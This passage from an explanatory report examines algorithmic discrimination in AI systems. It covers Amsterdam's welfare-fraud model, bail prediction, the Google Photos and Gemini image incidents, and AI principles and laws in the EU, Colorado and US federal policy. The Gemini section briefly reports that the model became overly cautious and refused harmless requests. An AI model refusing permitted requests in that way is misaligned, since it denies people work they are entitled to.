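Some of the gap between men and women may have been due to chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear nearly one time in five. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which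 left no direct comparison.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, instead ended the project in November 2023, saying that enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

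### The case for not building such systems

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. It persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

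Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still produced "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government has the right to judge people by predictions based on what others did. He also warned that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

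The childcare scandal supports this position. The harm a system does to a group is

number of people wrongly flagged × average harm to each.

A fairness correction changes how wrongful investigations are divided between groups. It may not reduce their total, and it does not reduce the harm each one does, which depends on the law and on how officials use their powers. If investigators can demand bank statements and enter homes on weak evidence, equal error rates only mean that innocent people in each group are equally likely to face this.

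Taken to its conclusion, though, this is an argument against intrusive investigations, whether software or people choose the targets. When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, investigators kept all their powers. The objection to the software itself is strongest when the software leads to more investigations, hides the reason for them or needs data that nobody would otherwise collect. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare claimants, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

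### The case for comparing software with people

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described ending it as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always maintained that the existing process discriminated.

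The best-known evidence that software can make better decisions than people comes from bail cases in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 550,000 defendants to build a model that predicted who would miss a court date if released. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The researchers estimated that following the model could cut crime, which in these data mainly meant missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities.

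Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is an instance of the selective labels problem. The researchers got around it by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 75 of a similar 100. The model selects ten of the lenient judge's 85 to jail as well. Because the outcomes of all 85 are known, the researchers could compare the remaining 75 with the 75 the strict judge released.

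The method would also work for welfare if a city assigned applications to caseworkers at random, but there is good reason to doubt that the result would be the same. Courts record whether a defendant appeared, whereas Smart Check predicted whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that this was open to interpretation, so the model may have learned to reproduce caseworkers' opinions instead of finding mistakes.

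The bail result also came from a simulation. Smart Check looked better than caseworkers in tests, but its advantage almost vanished in live use. New York's judges might also have overruled a model in ways that removed some of its benefit.

A court has to decide whether to release each defendant, but a city can select people to investigate at random instead of relying on a model or a caseworker's suspicions. Each innocent person then has the same chance of being investigated, so false positive rates are equal across groups on average, whatever the base rates. On the reading of Rotterdam's figures above, random selection would have found 210 rule-breakers per 1,000 investigations instead of 315. A city could reasonably accept that loss to avoid profiling anyone. Random checks also produce the representative data it would need to test a model.

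The bail study is a good reason to measure human decisions before assuming they are better than a model's. It doesn't show that a welfare model would outperform caseworkers, and neither Dutch city produced convincing evidence that its model did.

### When to deploy, pause or withdraw

An authority should first consider what happens to people the system wrongly flags. If their payments stop during a check, or an honest mistake can leave them with a ruinous debt, the authority should change those rules before building a model. It should also consult claimants and elected representatives while it is still willing to abandon the idea. Amsterdam continued after the Participation Council told it to stop, and informed its city councillors only in March 2023, after years of work.

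The next step is to compare the model with caseworkers, random selection and a simple rule on the same applications. Investigators should not know which method flagged an application. They should also check some applications that no method flagged, to estimate how many cases the methods miss. As in Amsterdam's first test, the results should have no consequences for applicants. The authority should decide in advance how much better the model must be and how large a gap between groups it will accept.

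The test also has to be large enough to detect a difference between groups. If the true rates of wrongly flagged people were 9% in one group and 11% in another, the city would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of Amsterdam's pilot, 7,000 applications would take about 13 months, close to the extra time de Koning wanted. His request was reasonable for a test without consequences, but much less reasonable if the model could send innocent people to investigators.

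Claimants need a way to contest their selection as well as the final decision. The Institute for Human Rights notes that a Dutch court reviewing a benefit decision looks mainly at the written reasons for it, and may never consider how the office chose that person for a check. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the national model selected, but there were only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. The low numbers don't show that most people agreed with the decision, since they had no way of knowing that a model had singled them out. A notice should tell claimants that a model selected them and list the information behind the score. Someone with the power to cancel the check should hear their objection, and payments should normally continue in the meantime.

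An authority should pause a live system if it flags far more people than expected, if a gap between groups exceeds the agreed limit, or if staff can't explain why it selected someone. It shouldn't wait for proof of discrimination, which may take thousands of cases. It should withdraw the system if the model can't clearly outperform random selection, or if nobody can find a label that separates fraud from honest mistakes. Rotterdam's model met both conditions for withdrawal. Amsterdam was right to stop live use, though it could have kept testing the model in a way that didn't affect applicants.

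Owners often abandon a system voluntarily once it attracts criticism. Of 40 contested systems in the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, at least 23 had been abandoned by December 2023. The owner's choice contributed to the decision in 15 of those cases, and a court contributed in six. Like the incident databases, this database covers only systems that somebody has challenged.

Withdrawing one model may leave similar ones running. In August 2025, five years after the benefits office shut down its model, the data protection regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). Whatever replaces a model needs the same tests for differences between groups. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased, and promised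 a report on human bias in the welfare process, which it had postponed several times by June 2025.

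## How incidents became written principles and law

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, governments, companies and campaigners had already published dozens of sets of principles for AI, most of which called for fairness. Some of these documents contain rules based on known failures, while others state a value and leave designers to work out what it forbids.

### Principles with and without cases

In October 2022 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One of its five principles for automated systems is protection from algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint supports this principle with real cases, including the hospital score that predicted cost, race corrections in medical formulas, a hiring tool that rejected women because most of the company's staff were men, and job advertisements that reached people of different races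 unequally.

These cases show why designers should check whether any input acts as a proxy for race, compare results by group before launch, look for a design with a smaller disparity if results differ, and keep testing after launch. The hospital score shows why leaving race out of the inputs is not enough.

The Blueprint never had legal force, and even willing designers found it hard to apply. In *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) point out that practitioners often lack detailed guidance because the relevant research is buried in technical papers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the paper's authors, had helped write the Blueprint.

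The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took the other approach in 2019. Its AI principles list non-discrimination, equality, diversity, fairness and social justice among the values that developers and users of AI should respect. They cite no incidents and don't define fairness, so Northpointe could have claimed that COMPAS met this standard because its scores were calibrated, while ProPublica pointed to its unequal error rates to claim that it failed.

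This vagueness has advantages. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD principles at the start, which would have been much harder if they had needed to choose between calibration and equal error rates. A broad principle also covers failures nobody has seen yet, but it gives designers little help with specific decisions.

### How often guidelines mention fairness

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidelines, by Jobin and colleagues in 2019, covered 84 documents, most of them from Western democracies. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency. According to *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021), another early survey, by Hagendorff, found fairness, privacy and accountability in about 80% of 22 guidelines. In 2023, Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents and found justice, equity or non-discrimination in about three-quarters.

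The surveys selected documents and grouped principles differently, so the slightly lower figure in 2023 doesn't show that fairness had become less popular. All three count mentions, so a document with one word about fairness counts as much as one with a chapter on it.

Hagendorff suggested that the most common principles are also the easiest to express in mathematics and build into software. If so, the guidelines may omit problems that can't be reduced to a formula. Amsterdam, for example, could calculate how many people its model wrongly flagged in each group, but had no such way to decide whether it should be predicting welfare fraud at all.

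Guidelines also rarely specify which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, a company may need to record applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring software discriminates, but doing so intrudes on their privacy. Public opinion doesn't settle such conflicts either. Kieslich and colleagues asked 1,099 people in Germany to rate designs for a system that detects tax fraud, varying how well each design met seven principles. Overall, respondents considered the principles about equally important, but some groups had quite different priorities from others.

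### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. WIRED tested the app in January 2018 with more than 40,000 animal photographs. The app could find many species but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The New York Times found in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

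The case shows how an incident can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses. Suppose the software made this mistake on one in 100,000 photographs of Black people. A test with 1,000 such photographs would have a 99% chance of missing it, but an app that processed a billion of them would make it about 10,000 times. An accuracy score would also give the mistake the same weight as confusing a cat with a dog. Alciné's complaint showed that some errors are much worse than others and that designers should look specifically for the worst ones.

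Google blocked the word, which guaranteed that nobody would see that label again but did nothing to improve how the software recognised Black people's faces. It also made the app worse at labelling zoo photographs. This was a sensible stopgap, because the harm was serious and the feature was trivial, but it is harder to defend after eight years.

The fix at one company also did not prevent the same failure at another. In 2021, Facebook users who had watched a video of Black men got an automated prompt to keep seeing videos about primates. Facebook apologised and switched the feature off. The industry had learned mainly to avoid one word after the 2015 case, when it should have drawn a principle covering any demeaning label in any product.

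### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it added racial diversity to pictures where it made no sense. Requests for German soldiers in 1943 produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced people who were not white. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it began to restore the feature that August.

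Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because image generators had often shown only one kind of person when a request did not specify who to show. He said the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

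The original aim was reasonable. If someone asks for a picture of a nurse, a system that always draws a white woman misrepresents nurses. But the instruction to show a range needed a condition attached:

| Request | What the picture should show |
|---|---|
| A nurse at work | Different kinds of people over many requests |
| A German soldier in 1943 | People who could plausibly have been there |
| A Black violinist | What the user asked for |

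Google's testers could have caught the fault by trying requests from each row of the table. A team that tests only for the problem behind the last scandal will check that images of nurses are diverse but won't test requests for images of soldiers.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites an incident in which a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

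The Blueprint and this order are both based on real failures, yet their rules are nearly opposite. Incidents are good evidence that a particular thing can go wrong, but the people who write the rules choose which incidents to cite.

Basing principles on scandals tends to favour harms that are easy to see. Anyone could understand the Google Photos error from a single screenshot. But Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same hospital score, and no patient could have seen this. Researchers found it only because they had access to medical records. Principles based only on scandals would probably have missed it, so designers also need to run routine tests without waiting for complaints.

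### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these principles binding on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts. The Act names no incidents, but several of its requirements address faults that the cases exposed.

A company that develops a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. The company must pay particular attention to bias where the system's outputs can influence its later inputs, as they did in the simulation of Oakland's drug patrols. Where appropriate, it must tell customers in the instructions how well the system performs for specific groups.

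For most face searches, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police. The rule would do little to protect someone like Alvi Choudhury if both reviewers merely agreed that he resembled the suspect.

Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. The Act as adopted therefore created an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. A developer may use sensitive data only if it:

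- strictly needs the data and cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymous data
- uses strong security, such as replacing names with codes, and limits who can see the data
- does not pass the data to anyone else
- deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- records why it needed the data.

These conditions guard against misuse like that at the Dutch benefits office, which kept nationality data it did not need and used it to choose whom to investigate. They also make long-term monitoring harder, because a developer that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a bias may need to collect it again to learn whether the bias has returned.

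None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some of the Act's bans already apply, including one on using profiling or personality alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

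The Act doesn't choose a fairness criterion or set a maximum gap between groups. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave those decisions to technical standards, regulators and courts. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 for separate rules for each sector instead of one general law. The earlier cases support this, because hospitals and police searches need different tests. But a general law covers sectors that have no specific rules yet.

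### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It would have required businesses to take care to avoid such discrimination, assess the likely effects of their high-risk systems and keep a written policy for managing the risks. After criticism from industry, a five-month delay and a federal lawsuit, the state repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

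The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A business must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct false information and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

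The definition of human review is unusually good. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, look at the primary evidence, understand the tool's main limitations and not simply default to its output. A review that considers only the software's match, as in Jacksonville, would fail this test. However, people can demand corrections only to the facts behind a score or prediction, not to the score or prediction itself.

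Colorado's new AI law does not require testing for discrimination. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), existing state discrimination law applies instead. Developers must tell customers about a tool's known risks and limitations, but a developer that never compares results by racial group may not know of any disparity to report.

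Other states give businesses better reasons to test. In Connecticut, a court may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor in an employment case. California normally requires a business to offer people either an alternative to an automated decision or an appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes an exemption for some tools that only assess an applicant's ability, provided they work without unlawfully discriminating. An employer would need test results to be confident that its tool qualified.

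Colorado's law also exempts many of the systems behind the best-known cases. The table compares the EU's list of high-risk systems with Colorado's duties to notify people and offer a review.

| Use of the system | On the EU's high-risk list? | Covered by Colorado's notice and review duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Targeting job advertisements | Yes | No, because advertising is exempt |
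| Choosing patients for extra care | Sometimes, as when it decides eligibility for public health care | Mostly no, because hospitals under federal health privacy law are largely exempt |
| Searching police photographs | Yes | No, because policing is not a covered area |
| Predicting reoffending | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Choosing welfare claims to investigate | Yes, if it helps officials to cut or reclaim benefits | Unclear, because the law covers public benefits but exempts fraud prevention |

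Employers and software vendors can both be liable for discrimination, each in proportion to its fault, and neither can use a contract to shift its share to the other. This division of liability would matter in a dispute like the one over Workday, which says it made none of the hiring decisions. A vendor is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, though people can still sue under discrimination law. The attorney general usually has to give a business 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year and assumed that the attorney general's department would need less than half of one additional full-time position.

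As of 20 November 2026, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general published draft rules in October and told businesses that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. Three consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

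### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has been moving away from disparate impact, the idea behind most of the Blueprint's advice on discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising its enforcement. The stated reasons were that disparate impact makes almost any difference in outcomes look like discrimination and pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

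The retreat then reached state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The court paused enforcement because Colorado was about to replace the law, so it never ruled on these arguments.

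The objection to the exception had some merit, since the exception applied different standards to discrimination depending on its purpose. The new law has no such exception. The other objection assumes that a company can reduce a disparity only by treating people differently by race. That is sometimes true, but the hospital score's designers could have reduced its disparity without knowing anyone's race, by predicting illness instead of cost.

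On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) reports that, under the statement, a company may be deceiving customers if it steers an AI system towards an undisclosed ideological aim instead of what they asked for. The FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's 2024 law appeared to force companies to do this, and that federal law overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. It had many of the same concerns about that law's replacement, whose liability rules it believes will pressure developers to alter their models' outputs.

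Critics reject both the FTC's reasoning and its authority. EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with a state law, and that the FTC has no power to override those laws. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the judge of truth. The 2024 law required steps against algorithmic discrimination, and Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that it did not expressly require ideological bias.

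Gemini's pictures of soldiers show that the FTC's general worry has some basis, because Google had tuned the model in a way that users did not know about and that made some pictures false. But Colorado's law covers decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. It exempts general chatbots that are not marketed for such decisions and whose terms forbid using them that way.

The argument also depends on a model's original output being accurate. A model trained on the ratings of supervisors who underrate Black employees is inaccurate before anybody corrects it. A rule against suppressing accuracy needs to specify what the model should be accurate about, and require that accuracy to be tested against something better than the biased ratings.

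The FTC took comments until 31 July 2026. Even a final policy statement would not strike down a state law, because only a court ruling or an act of Congress could do that. Disparate impact also remains part of employment law despite the federal retreat, so workers can still bring claims like Derek Mobley's. But a worker usually has to prove a disparity without seeing the employer's data, which a government investigator could demand, so more cases will go unnoticed with less federal enforcement.

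### Whether principles change practice

In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects what software developers decide. They gave 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work to 63 students and 105 professionals. Some participants first received the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and were told to consider it. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of participants who did not receive it.

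This is good evidence that giving someone a general code just before a decision has little effect on that decision. It is weaker evidence about principles as a whole, because the decisions were hypothetical and the experiment could not show what happens when a manager enforces a code for years or a customer writes it into a contract.

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers build models to predict people's mathematical ability, and randomly varied the conditions they worked under. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers with better data also worked harder on the problem. The engineers' race, sex and scores on a test of unconscious bias did not predict how biased their models were. Requiring engineers to obtain representative data therefore looks more useful than asking them to be fair-minded.

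Interviews inside companies suggest why principles have so little effect. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Christin and colleagues found that employees responsible for ethics struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised launching products. Companies rewarded staff for improving metrics, but ethics was hard to quantify, and employees who raised problems took a personal risk.

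In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and found that it could give employees an official reason to raise concerns. They also warned that staff may misuse a checklist that doesn't suit their work, for example by ticking boxes without thinking. The study didn't measure whether the checklist made any product fairer.

Public testing has a better record, though the evidence is limited. The companies named in *Gender Shades* cut their errors within months, whereas few New York employers published the audits that the city's law calls for. This may be because the *Gender Shades* audit gave each company a specific error rate to reduce, and companies could not avoid the test by deciding that it did not apply to them. No study has directly compared vague principles, specific requirements and public tests in similar companies, so it isn't clear how much each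 contributes.

### Turning a principle into a requirement

The Blueprint asks people to design and use automated systems in an equitable way. Nobody can check that as it stands. For a score that chooses patients for extra care, a checkable version might read:

*Each year, and before using a new version, the vendor must compare patients whose scores are close to the programme's cut-off. No racial group with enough patients to test may have, on average, over 0.5 more active chronic conditions than the rest. An independent reviewer must repeat the calculation. If the score fails, hospitals must stop automatic referrals based on it until it passes.*

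The measure comes from the hospital case, where the gap at the cut-off was 1.0 and would have exceeded the limit of 0.5. The wording covers every racial group and every vendor, so it does more than fix one product. The limit is a policy choice, and writing it down lets patients and doctors argue for a different one.

The requirement also has to deal with chance. Let d be the measured gap, s the standard deviation of the number of conditions (how much it varies between patients), and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of patients in the two groups. The 95% interval for the true gap is roughly

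d ± 1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The score should pass only if the whole interval is below 0.5. The table uses invented results with s = 3.

| Patients in each group | Measured gap | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | Not enough data |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Pass |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Fail |

Under this rule a vendor gains nothing by testing too few people. If the rule instead assumed that a score was fair until proven unfair, the vendor in the first row could pass by keeping its sample small.

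A score that chooses patients at random might still meet the requirement, because it produces no gap if the groups are equally sick overall, but it doesn't find the sickest patients. The requirement therefore also needs a minimum for quality, such as the share of all chronic conditions found among the selected patients. A minimum of 13% would have ruled out Obermeyer and colleagues' model for total costs (10.5%) and allowed the one for chronic conditions (14.8%).

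Diagnoses can be missing, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison with blood pressure and laboratory results, as the original study did, and investigate if these show a larger gap.

Many hospitals don't have 1,600 Black patients near the cut-off, so the requirement puts the duty on the vendor, which can combine data from many customers. The maker of the hospital score did this when it repeated the researchers' analysis.
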